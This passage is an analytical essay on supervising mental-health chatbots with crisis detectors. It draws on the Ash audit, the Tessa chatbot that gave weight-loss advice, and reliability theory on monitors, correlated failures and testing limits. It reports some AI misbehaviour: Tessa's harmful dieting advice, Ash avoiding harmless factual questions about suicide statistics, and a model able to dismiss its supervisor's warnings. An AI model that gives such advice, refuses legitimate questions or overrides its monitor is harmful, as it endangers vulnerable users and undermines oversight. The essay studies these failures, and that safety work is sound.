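Altogether, the classifier missed 80 confirmed cases, and the model gave crisis resources in 77 of them.

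The three remaining cases all involved self-harm without suicidal intent. In one, the user wrote an ambiguous abbreviation just before the session ended. In another, Ash got the user to promise to contact someone but gave no hotline until two sessions later. In the third, Ash calmed the user down without mentioning any resources, though the user had received some a week earlier and received them again three days afterwards. That user later wrote that the urge to self-harm had gone away after the conversation. The researchers counted all three as failures, which is a strict standard. The measure is also rough, because the user in the third case may have been helped more than some of the 77 who got a hotline number.

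This method can't detect cases that both the judge and the classifier missed, because the psychologists read only what the judge had flagged. The judge's instructions could lead it to miss a message like Dana's turn 6. They list relief and "wrapping things up with finality" among the indirect signs of suicidal thinking, but they also rule out flagging an isolated ambiguous statement, and turn 6 fits both descriptions equally well.

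To check for missed cases, clinicians read 600 of the 20,000 conversations, chosen at random, without seeing the judge's or classifier's decisions. Six contained suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The judge had flagged all six, and the model had given crisis resources in each. This is reassuring, but having only six cases limits what can be inferred statistically about rarer failures.

The audit does not report the classifier's sensitivity, but we can guess at it from the published figures. The judge and the classifier both flagged 456 conversations. If all of these were real cases, the classifier found 456 of the 536 real cases that the judge flagged, or 85%. But many of the 456 were probably false alarms, because only 6 of the judge's 11 flags in the random sample were right. If 1% of all conversations contained a real case, as in that sample, there were about 200 in the 20,000. The classifier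 missed at least 80 of those, so it found at most 120, or 60%. This estimate rests on six conversations and could be far off, but I would be surprised if the classifier alone were good enough to rely on.

### When the model covers for the supervisor

One user explained a private code to Ash in which shapes and symbols stood for things like self-harm, and colours showed the level of risk. Later, the user wrote only in the code. The classifier did not flag these messages because they did not explicitly mention suicide or self-harm. The language model interpreted the code correctly and gave crisis resources.

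A classifier could in principle learn to connect the later messages with the earlier explanation, but it would need the same broad ability to follow a conversation that makes language models impossible to verify. The Simplex architecture assumes that the simple component is the trustworthy one. This holds for a brake, but simplicity is a disadvantage in a component that has to understand people.

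In Ash, the unverified language model made up for the supervisor's mistakes, so the audit's good result depends on that model. Without separation between the two, Slingshot can't replace the model and keep the result. If a new version were worse at picking up hints, the classifier would still miss the same cases and nothing else would catch them.

The audit does not show how often the classifier made up for a failure by the model, because it does not report whether the model also gave crisis resources in the 456 conversations that both the classifier and the judge flagged. If the model nearly always did, the classifier added little except a more prominent banner.

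Tests of Ash's model alone, with the classifier and banner switched off, suggest that it needs a supervisor. Only 0.4% of its replies to prompts about suicide and self-harm were harmful, compared with 8.2% to 44% for six general-purpose models of the time. But when the researchers added a one-line pretext to the same prompts, Ash's figure rose to 10%, about the same as Gemini 3 Flash's. The language model that graded the replies may have made mistakes, but they are unlikely to explain a rise of that size.

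The model also avoided answering harmless factual questions. Asked, for instance, how many people die by suicide each year, it might frustrate a student or a bereaved parent. It answered such questions directly 5% of the time, while three GPT-5 models always did. The researchers concede that the model's caution could reflect "indiscriminate avoidance" as easily as good judgement.

The audit looked for missed crises but did not count how many people saw a banner they didn't need. It covered suicide and self-harm but not delusions, mania or eating disorders. People who agree to share their conversations may differ from those who refuse, and someone hiding a crisis seems more likely to refuse. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot.

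In slides on the FDA's website, Slingshot AI presents Ash as a consumer wellbeing app for daily struggles such as stress and relationships. Despite that label, about one in a hundred conversations contains suicidal thoughts or self-harm, judging by the random sample. The company was more worried about British rules than American ones. In January 2026 it told users in the United Kingdom that it was withdrawing the app there because it might break regulations, according to Aguilar (2026), in *FDA clears AI to detect 14 conditions from CT. What's next?* Ash had launched there only in July 2025. The Society for Digital Mental Health complains in its slides that general-purpose chatbots, which people also use for therapy, face no comparable pressure.

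### How Tessa changed

Tessa was a chatbot for preventing eating disorders. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, helped lead the team that built it, with funding from the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity. Tessa led people through a programme on body image with a limited set of prewritten replies, because its designers thought AI wasn't ready for these users. "By design it, it couldn't go off the rails," Fitzsimmons-Craft said in Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023).

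Events then went as follows, according to Michigan Public unless another source is named:

- **February 2022:** NEDA launches Tessa, according to KSHB's *Chatbot intended to help people with eating disorders turns 'harmful'*. A company called Cass runs it free of charge.
- **During 2022:** Cass upgrades its systems. The upgrade includes a question-and-answer feature that uses generative AI to write new replies.
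- **October 2022:** Monika Ostroff, who runs another eating-disorder charity, reports that Tessa has told her to replace "unhealthy" snacks with healthy ones. The wording soon disappears.
- **Early 2023:** By Cass's account, NEDA reports a reply from the generative feature that falls outside its guidelines, and Cass deals with it. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, later says she does not know which incident Cass means.
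- **31 March 2023:** Thompson tells volunteers that NEDA will close its helpline, which is more than 20 years old, and begin to pivot to Tessa.
- **Late May 2023:** Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who has had an eating disorder, asks Tessa how it supports people like her. It gives her weight-loss advice, including a calorie limit and a weekly target.
- **30 May 2023:** NEDA takes Tessa down, less than a day after Maxwell sends it screenshots.

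NEDA at first issued a statement dismissing Maxwell's account. It deleted the statement once the evidence supported her, according to *NEDA Suspends AI Chatbot for Giving Harmful Eating Disorder Advice* (2023).

Nobody disputes that a generative feature had been added to Tessa, whose designers had ruled one out, but the parties disagree about who was responsible. Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, said that NEDA's contract covered the upgrade. Thompson said that Cass had never told NEDA about it and that NEDA would not have approved it. Fitzsimmons-Craft read Maxwell's conversation and concluded that an error or a newly enabled feature had given Tessa abilities like ChatGPT's.

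Rauws and Fitzsimmons-Craft also disagree about the source of the October 2022 snack advice. Rauws said it came from Tessa's prewritten text and had nothing to do with generative AI, but Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team had written it.

### Why the earlier checks no longer applied

The argument for Tessa's safety was that every reply came from a fixed set of texts, all of which experts had read and approved, so no reply would contain dieting advice.

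Cass's upgrade made the first premise false, because the generative feature could write replies that were not in the approved set. The conclusion then had no support, even though the approved texts were as good as before. The studies of Tessa lost their relevance for the same reason. KSHB mentions two small studies in which the chatbot reduced people's concerns about weight, but both tested a version that could send only approved texts.

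If Rauws is right about the snack advice, the second premise had also failed, months earlier, when someone added a text to the set without the experts' approval. Either way, the chatbot on NEDA's website had kept its name but was no longer the one the researchers had examined.

A simple supervisor could have prevented this by comparing each of Cass's replies with the approved list before it reached the screen and blocking anything else. Cass's upgrades must not have been able to change the supervisor, for the same reason that Sha keeps the fast sorting program away from the checker. The supervisor would then have blocked every message from the generative feature, and NEDA would have found out on the first day instead of from a stranger's screenshots. Even the rule that Lyu and colleagues wrote years later, which forbids numeric targets when the subject is disordered eating, should have stopped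 the advice that Maxwell got, provided that the model supplying the facts had classified the subject correctly.

Woebot Health made the same change to its scripted chatbot in the same period, but it treated the generative version as a new, unproven product, used it only in a trial and read every reply afterwards.

Reading every text in advance rules out dieting tips, but it does not stop a cheerful reply from reaching someone in despair. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that Tessa was never truly rule-based, because even the researchers' version included a proprietary algorithm for nuanced responses. Its example is a user who wrote about hating their appearance and having no friends or achievements. Tessa answered, "Keep on recognising your great qualities!" I don't think this proves the point, since a purely rule-based chatbot can also send an approved text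 at the wrong moment. Tessa's designers knew about such problems. Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues (2022) devoted *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* to them, a month before the launch.

NEDA had also planned to close its human helpline as it came to rely on Tessa. When it switched the chatbot off, the helpline was no longer available as a fallback for the tens of thousands of people who had contacted it each year. NEDA still offered a screening tool and a map of resources. The helpline had been slow, with an average wait of nearly seven days for information.

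### Other chatbots built for mental health

Rule-based chatbots are still used for eating disorders. One of them, JEM, covers body image and runs in Australia and Canada. *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* (Sharp and Hu, 2026) reports a survey of 230 users, who rated JEM's usability at 86.5 out of 100 in Australia and 89.5 in Canada. Many people evidently don't mind a scripted chatbot on a narrow subject. However, the respondents were volunteers, so the survey probably missed people who gave up on JEM, and it had no comparison group.

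Therabot, a chatbot from Dartmouth College that writes its own replies, was the first generative mental-health chatbot with clinical results in a published trial, according to VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026). In a trial that Xi (2026) summarises in *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms*, its users improved more than people on a waiting list. But according to Information for Practice's *Regulators struggle to keep up with the fast-moving and complicated landscape*, a human monitored every exchange and intervened if a reply was harmful or lacked a basis in evidence. The trial therefore tested a language model with a human supervisor, and its result is weak evidence about the safety of the same model with a classifier in the human's place. A company with a million users could not afford to have people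 read every exchange.

The benefit may not extend to other chatbots or groups of patients. *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression* (Shroff, 2026) summarises a trial in which another chatbot did not help people with anxiety or depression around the time of a birth.

Limbic is probably the most widely used within health services. One Mind's *Limbic* (2026), a promotional listing, states that it has supported more than 600,000 patients and that no other AI chatbot for mental health has Class II approval as a medical device. The approval is presumably British, since undated slides on the FDA's website report no known case of the agency clearing an AI chatbot for mental health. Neither the approval nor the number of patients shows how often Limbic misses a crisis.

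Yara AI came closest to the switching design in the Simplex architecture. It had one mode for emotional support and another for getting people to outside help as quickly as possible. It also filtered users' messages and used AI agents to monitor the chatbot. Its founders closed it in November 2025, as Lazzaro (2025) reported in *The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down*. Money had run out in July, but co-founder Joe Braidwood said safety worries had made him reluctant to raise more. He thought the line between everyday stress and serious illness was too unclear for the system to know when to switch modes, and that language models were poor at noticing small signs that build up over time.

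Braidwood also said that nothing alarming had ever happened on Yara, which had a few thousand users. In a given week, 0.15% of ChatGPT's users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, 3,000 active Yara users would include four or five such people every week. People who seek out a therapy app are probably at higher risk than ChatGPT's users. Yara's second mode may have served them well, but without an audit like Ash's, alarming incidents could also have gone unnoticed.

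## How far a monitor can lower the probability of failure

A supervised chatbot fails a person in crisis when the detector misses the crisis and the language model then answers badly. Engineers who assess protection systems for nuclear reactors and aircraft have learned not to trust estimates of such double failures that come from multiplying the two separate failure rates. If the detector misses one crisis in ten and the model mishandles one in twenty, that calculation gives a double failure in one crisis out of 200.

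### Why failure rates cannot be multiplied

Multiplying is correct only if the failures are independent, meaning that the model is no more likely to mishandle a crisis that the detector missed than one it caught. But some crises are harder to recognise than others, and what is hard for one component tends to be hard for the other. Suppose that 80% of crises are explicit and 20% are indirect, like the remark about the dog by Dana, the fictional user from the earlier conversation:

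| | Explicit crises | Indirect crises | All crises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all crises | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| Model answers badly | 1% | 21% | 5% |
| Detector misses the crisis | 5% | 30% | 10% |
| Both happen | 0.05% | 6.3% | 1.3% |

These numbers are invented. Within each type of crisis, the two failures are independent, so the last row is the product of the two rows above it. Across all crises, both components fail in 1.3% of cases (13 people in 1,000 crises) rather than the 0.5% (5 people) expected if the failures were independent overall, because most of the failures occur on the same indirect messages.

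In general, let θ_A be the chance that component A fails on a particular case and θ_B the chance that component B does. Both vary from case to case, with averages *p*_A and *p*_B. The chance that both fail on a randomly chosen case is

*p*_A × *p*_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the same cases tend to be hard for both components and negative if cases hard for one tend to be easy for the other. In the table it is 0.013 − 0.005 = 0.008, which is larger than the product.

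*Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2012) describes experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. The programs failed together more often than independence would predict, but having two still helped on average. At best, two components never fail on the same case. At worst, the better one fails only on cases where the other also fails, so the pair is no better than that component alone. For the chatbot in the table, the pair's probability of failure is therefore between 0% and 5%, and assuming independence gives only one of the possible values in that range.

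Littlewood and Povyakalo also describe engineers who were licensing a protection system with two programs. The engineers assumed failure rates of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻², which they considered pessimistic, and multiplied them to claim 10⁻⁶. They hoped the pessimism would make up for any modest dependence between the programs' failures. Littlewood and Povyakalo were sceptical and calculated how much testing such a claim would need, using rates of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. If assessors are 90% confident that the failures are no worse than independent, the system must respond correctly 43,667 times in a row to support a claim of 10⁻⁶. If they are 99% confident, 1,055 times is enough.

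### A component that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a case where multiplying probabilities is justified. The idea came from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. One runs about 100,000 lines of software, and nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much code had no faults. Its target was at most one failure in 1,000 demands (occasions when the reactor has to shut down). The other system is hard-wired and far simpler, so engineers might reasonably believe that its design has no faults.

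Littlewood and Rushby call a component "perfect" if it will never fail in the way that matters, however long it is in use. Nobody can be certain of this, so they work with the probability that the component is imperfect. Write *p*_A for the chance that the complex component fails on a random demand, and *p*_B for the chance that the simple one is imperfect. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The system fails only if both components fail. A perfect component never fails, so the system can fail only if the complex component fails *and* the simple one is imperfect.
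2. Assume the worst about an imperfect simple component, which is that it fails every time the complex one does. The chance of a system failure is then at most the chance that the complex component fails and the simple one is imperfect.
3. Whether the simple component is perfect is a fact about the whole component, settled before any demand arrives. A hard demand makes the complex component more likely to fail, but it can't make the simple one any less perfect. These two events are therefore independent, and we may multiply their probabilities:

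P(system fails) ≤ *p*_A × *p*_B.

In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) explain the third step with two urns. One holds every demand the system might meet, and the other holds every program the developers of the simple component might have written. Drawing a difficult demand from the first urn does not affect which program is drawn from the second.

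A proof of correctness does not make *p*_B zero, because a program can meet its specification and still fail if the specification is wrong. Littlewood and Rushby consider values of *p*_B between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible for a simple component that engineers have verified thoroughly.

There is a further complication, which is that nobody knows *p*_A or *p*_B exactly. If assessors see the complex component fail in a test, they may begin to suspect that the developers misunderstood what the system was for, and the same misunderstanding could have affected the simple component. Littlewood and Rushby put all such worries into one number, *C*, the probability of a common cause. This is a single fault that defeats both components, such as a shared sensor that gives a wrong reading. They assume that the system is certain to fail if such a fault exists, so the bound becomes

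P(system fails) ≤ *C* + (1 − *C*) × *p*_A × *p*_B.

Their example uses 10⁻³ for the complex component, 10⁻² for the simple one and 10⁻⁵ for common causes:

10⁻⁵ + (1 − 10⁻⁵) × 10⁻³ × 10⁻² ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁵.

This is one failure in 50,000 demands, compared with one in 1,000 for the complex component alone. It's a large improvement from adding a simple component that has a one in 100 chance of being faulty.

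Half of the remaining risk comes from *C*, the term for common causes. If engineers lowered each component's probability of failure to 10⁻⁴, the product of the two would fall a thousandfold, to 10⁻⁸, but the bound would fall only from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to about 10⁻⁵. British guidance for nuclear systems recommends claiming a probability of no less than 10⁻⁵ for common causes, so improving the components further would barely lower the bound.

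Zhao and colleagues require only that the simple component be "quasi-perfect", meaning that its failure rate is below some tiny number ε. If *p*_B is now the chance that the component is not quasi-perfect, the bound is ε(1 − *p*_B) + *p*_A × *p*_B, before any allowance for common causes. For a reactor that needs its protection system about twice a year for 50 years, ε could be 10⁻⁴, which gives a 99% chance of no failure in the reactor's lifetime.

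### Monitors and false alarms

At Sizewell, both systems can do the same job. In a supervised chatbot, the language model does all the ordinary work and the supervisor watches for trouble, as monitors do on aircraft. Littlewood and Rushby adapt their result to this arrangement. Since the complex component now runs continuously, they use failure rates per hour:

- rate of missed failures ≤ *M*₁ + *F*_A × *P*₁
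- rate of false alarms ≤ *M*₂ + *F*_B × *P*₂

Here *F*_A is how often the complex component fails dangerously, and *P*₁ is the chance that the monitor is imperfect at detecting these failures. *P*₂ is the chance that the monitor can raise false alarms, and *F*_B is how often it would raise them if it can. *M*₁ and *M*₂ cover faults in anything the two components share.

Suppose a complex component fails once in 10,000 hours, the monitor has a one in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, and shared parts cause a missed failure once in 10 million hours. The bound on the rate of missed failures is then 10⁻⁷ + 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or one in five million hours.

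The bound on false alarms does not contain *F*_A, so making the complex component more reliable does not reduce them. A monitor can raise a false alarm in any of the many hours when nothing is wrong. Littlewood and Rushby therefore ask for much stronger evidence against false alarms when these would have serious consequences. They suggest a *P*₂ of about 10⁻⁶, unless testing shows that even an imperfect monitor would rarely raise false alarms.

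A monitor's false alarm can make an emergency more dangerous. In May 1997, American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, went into a series of stalls. A monitor that checked one of the aircraft's data connections for faults treated any roll-rate reading above 40 degrees per second as implausible. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered an automatic reset, and the pilots' main instrument displays went blank while they were trying to recover.

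The monitor met its specification, but the rule it applied was at fault. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that "a perfect monitor is only as good as the properties that it monitors". A fast roll indicates a broken connection more reliably on some flights than on others, so they argue that perfection is the wrong measure for this indicator. Engineers have to measure how often it is right.

### A fuel warning ignored by design

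In February 2005, an Airbus A340 was nearing the end of a flight from Hong Kong to London when one of its four engines lost power. A few minutes later, another began to fail. The crew saved the second engine by opening the valves that connect the engines' fuel supplies. They landed in Amsterdam on three engines. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch's *Report on the incident to Airbus A340-642, registration G-VATL* (2007) found that the aircraft had enough fuel to reach London, but not in the tanks that fed those two engines.

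Two computers were meant to move fuel into the tanks that feed the engines and warn the crew if a level fell too low. The one that their own checks rated healthier was in charge. Almost eight hours before the engine lost power, that computer lost its outputs, so neither its commands to the valves nor its warnings to the cockpit got through. The other computer did not take over, probably because earlier faults had given it an even lower health rating. EASA (2006), the European aviation regulator, likewise attributed the incident to an unannounced computer fault that stopped both the automatic transfers and the warnings.

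The aircraft had a separate low-fuel signal for such a failure, but its designers had programmed the warning system to ignore this signal unless both fuel computers had failed. One of them was still sending data, so the system ignored the signal. The tank was losing about 1,000 kg every half hour, and the signal was set to trigger at 704 to 840 kg. If the designers had let it through, the crew would have had more than 20 minutes' warning.

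Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms, since the fuel computers had more sensor data and could judge the fuel level more accurately. They treat the incident as essentially a common-cause failure. The designers misunderstood how to judge a fuel computer's health and built the mistake into both the fuel computers and the warning system. The separate signal was meant to protect against a failure of the fuel computers, but it depended on their status.

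Frequent alarms had also made the crews and engineers less attentive. Crews could expect a fault message from one of the fuel computers on about half their flights. A reset usually cleared it, and maintenance staff largely ignored the messages.

The Air Accidents Investigation Branch recommended that the separate signal always trigger a warning, and Airbus changed the wiring and software accordingly. Littlewood and Rushby would also have monitored how the fuel was distributed among the tanks. A wrong distribution would have shown up early in the flight, and they think this check would rarely have raised a false alarm.

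The Sword Health supervisor had a similar weakness in about half of its test conversations, where the same model wrote the replies and could dismiss warnings.

### Why the result does not cover a crisis detector

Littlewood and Rushby's result requires a simple component that might be perfect. A crisis detector is known to be imperfect, since every detector that researchers have tested has missed crises. With *p*_B = 1, the bound becomes

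*C* + (1 − *C*) × *p*_A,

which is at least as large as *p*_A, the language model's own failure rate. If the model mishandles 5% of crises, the theorem guarantees only what was already obvious, that the supervised system does no worse than about 5%.

The detector may still help a great deal. In the invented example, it reduced failures from 5% to 1.3%. But that improvement depends on the covariance, which a developer has to measure because it cannot be deduced from the design.

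The argument still fails if the detector only has to be quasi-perfect. The best detector discussed earlier missed 1% of crises in a favourable test with simulated messages, and ε would have to be much smaller than that to be useful. The same problem affects false takeovers, because a detector known to raise false alarms has *P*₂ = 1, so their rate has to be estimated from tests.

The result does apply to simpler parts of a supervisor. Suppose a language model writes an unapproved phone number in one reply in 1,000, and a filter that blocks such numbers has a 1 in 100 chance of containing a fault. If *C* is 10⁻⁵, an unapproved number reaches someone in at most about one reply in 50,000. The result applies here because checking a number against a list doesn't require interpreting what a person means.

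Common causes of failure are also a bigger problem in a conversation than in a reactor. Littlewood and Rushby expect engineers to make *M*₁ small, because shared sensors rarely fail and can be improved. A chatbot and its detector both read the person's words, and ambiguous wording is one of the main reasons either fails. A second classifier that reads the same message may therefore add little. A different source of information, such as the questionnaire about danger signs that the medical chatbot CLARITY shows every user, could add more.

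Littlewood and Povyakalo note that two components can fail together even less often than if their failures were independent, provided the cases that are hard for one are easy for the other. For instance, a fixed word list works as well in the hundredth message as in the first, while a language model's safeguards can weaken in a long conversation. But the language model can understand hints that are not on the list. It is doubtful that developers can rely on this effect, since they would need to know in advance which crises each component will miss.

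### Three failures in 80

The audit of the mental-health chatbot Ash comes closest to measuring how often both components fail together in real use. Among the 80 confirmed cases that the classifier missed, the language model gave no crisis resources in three (3.75%). This is encouraging, but it does not show that the two components fail independently.

In *Beyond Simulations*, the model failed in three of the 80 cases that the classifier missed, or about 4%. To tell whether the two fail independently, we would also need the model's failure rate in the cases that the classifier caught, which the paper does not report. If that rate was also about 4%, the failures could be independent. If it was 0.4%, the model was roughly ten times as likely to fail when the classifier had missed the crisis.

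The 3.75% figure is also probably too low, because the 80 cases leave out any crisis that both the classifier and the audit's judge, a language model, missed. Ash seems more likely than average to miss a crisis that obscure. The sample is also small, so even without this bias, the 95% confidence interval for the model's failure rate runs from 0.8% to 10.6%.

*Beyond Simulations* tries to correct for what the judge missed. The judge found all six crises in a separate random sample, but with so few cases, its true sensitivity could be as low as 54%. Dividing the three known failures by 0.54 gives an estimate of up to 5.5 failures in the 20,000 conversations.

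I don't think this correction is safe. It assumes that the judge is as good at spotting conversations in which Ash failed as those in which Ash succeeded, but Ash succeeded in all six crises used to measure the judge. There is therefore no evidence for the kind of independence between the judge and the chatbot that the correction assumes.

### How many crises a test needs

The random sample avoids this problem because clinicians read all 600 of its conversations, whether or not anything had flagged them. They found no failures. The rule of three, used earlier for detectors, puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/*n* after *n* cases without a failure. The exact bound, which matters when *n* is small, is

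*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For 600 conversations, this gives 0.5%, the bound that *Beyond Simulations* reports. This bound is weak evidence that the chatbot handles crises well, because only about 1% of the conversations contained one. A chatbot that mishandled half of all crises would still fail in only about 0.5% of conversations, and one that mishandled every crisis would fail in about 1%.

People who need the supervisor will want to know how often it fails in a crisis. Only six of the 600 conversations contained one, and with *n* = 6 the formula gives an upper limit of 39%. A chatbot that mishandled 39% of crises would still have a one in 20 chance of handling six in a row correctly. Ash is very likely much better than that, since it gave crisis resources in nearly all of the 80 cases that its classifier missed. But those cases came through the judge, and the random sample alone can't rule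 out a failure rate of one in three.

Stronger claims quickly become expensive:

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Crises needed, with no failures | Random conversations to read, if 1% contain a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Fails in fewer than 1 in 10 crises | 29 | about 3,000 |
| Fewer than 1 in 100 | 299 | about 30,000 |
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 300,000 |
| Fewer than 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 3 million |

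A clinician who spent one minute on each conversation would need 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work, to read three million. If the clinician found one failure, supporting the same claim would take about 47,000 crises instead of 30,000. If the developers then changed the language model to fix the failure, the old results would no longer apply to the system in use.

Developers have ways to reduce the work, but each weakens the result. If they let a judge choose which conversations clinicians read, as the Ash audit did, the result depends on what the judge misses. If they use simulated patients, it depends on how closely the simulations resemble real people. A company with enough users would soon encounter 30,000 crises, but someone would still have to find them.

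*Beyond Simulations* warns that 600 conversations may be too few to detect rare but serious failures. An audit of this size can show that a chatbot doesn't fail routinely. But testing alone can't realistically show that a chatbot of Ash's size has failure rates as low as those in Littlewood and Rushby's example.

### Guarding AI with components that use AI

Bloomfield and Rushby apply this way of thinking to AI in general. They don't believe anyone can currently show that a large learned component is free of dangerous faults. They would rather put little trust in it and surround it with simpler guards, at least some of which engineers can verify by traditional methods.

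Their clearest success is an uncrewed aircraft that must stay inside a permitted area. AI can fly it, while an ordinary navigation system checks its position and an ordinary guidance system takes over at the boundary. Neither of these two systems uses machine learning, so together they could be "possibly perfect", and Littlewood and Rushby's result could apply.

A self-driving car is harder to guard, because the guard has to recognise a pedestrian to check whether the car is about to hit one. That usually takes machine learning, so the guard has the same weakness it was supposed to cover. Guards without machine learning, such as simple emergency braking, miss some dangers and may brake too often. A crisis detector has the same problem as the car's guard.

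Bloomfield and Rushby think that if two learned components monitor each other, using different designs probably helps, but that nobody can establish how much in a particular case. They see "no feasible way to validate failure independence", though tests can support modest confidence that failures are independent and may reveal that they are not. They give the example of a pedestrian whom another car threw under the wheels of a self-driving taxi. They doubt that any test set would have included this, and such a case could easily defeat several different systems at once.

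They would still use unverified guards, as one in a series of defences. A nuclear power station has a control system for normal running, a limitation system that steps in when the plant drifts towards danger, and a verified shutdown system. The limitation system does not have to be perfect, because its job is to make shutdowns rare. A crisis classifier could serve a similar purpose in a chatbot, but a chatbot has no equivalent of the shutdown system, because no reply is known to make a person safe.

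Bloomfield and Rushby are less optimistic about guards for general-purpose language models than for systems with a specific function. Designers of a medical chatbot can list the ways it might do harm, but designers of a general chatbot would have to anticipate every use. A general guard also has to judge the situation it is in, and Bloomfield and Rushby expect it to provide only weak assurance, which they associate with roughly one failure in 1,000. Demonstrating even that rate by testing a chatbot in crises would take about 3,000 crises without a failure.

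Part of their case is that language models work by statistical association and have no explicit model of the world. That claim looks dated, and they allow that language models may learn implicit world models in training. But the argument about guards doesn't depend on this claim, because a language model that understands people very well could still fail at a rate that nobody has established.

*Beyond Simulations* argues instead that developers should first train the model for the task and then add an independent detector, because a guard acting at the moment of each message can't fully make up for a model that misunderstands distress. In Ash, the model did compensate for most of the detector's failures. Bloomfield and Rushby could reply that this is a reason to expect good performance but doesn't bound how often both will fail. I think both views are right, and a developer should want a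 better model as well as a guard, without treating either as proof of safety.

Evidence about a system's design lets engineers predict more from the same amount of testing. With no other evidence, engineers who have seen *n* hours without a failure can expect only about *n* more. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, if they already have 95% confidence that the system contains no faults, they can expect about 10*n* more. They could then release a few copies, watch them closely, and use each year of safe operation to justify a larger release. Nobody understands the design of a language model well enough to justify the initial 95% confidence.

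Philip Koopman, who writes on the safety of self-driving cars, objects that this gradual approach exposes early users to more risk. He accepts the approach when developers have good reasons for confidence beforehand, but not when they rely on testing and experience alone. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that early users face more risk, but argue that the approach is still ethical if the initial risk is tolerable.

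Gradual release also depends on noticing failures. Airlines and regulators investigate every serious incident, and an engine that stops in flight is hard to overlook. If a chatbot misses the meaning of Dana's remark about the dog, Dana may close the app, and the conversation will look like any other that ended without an alarm.
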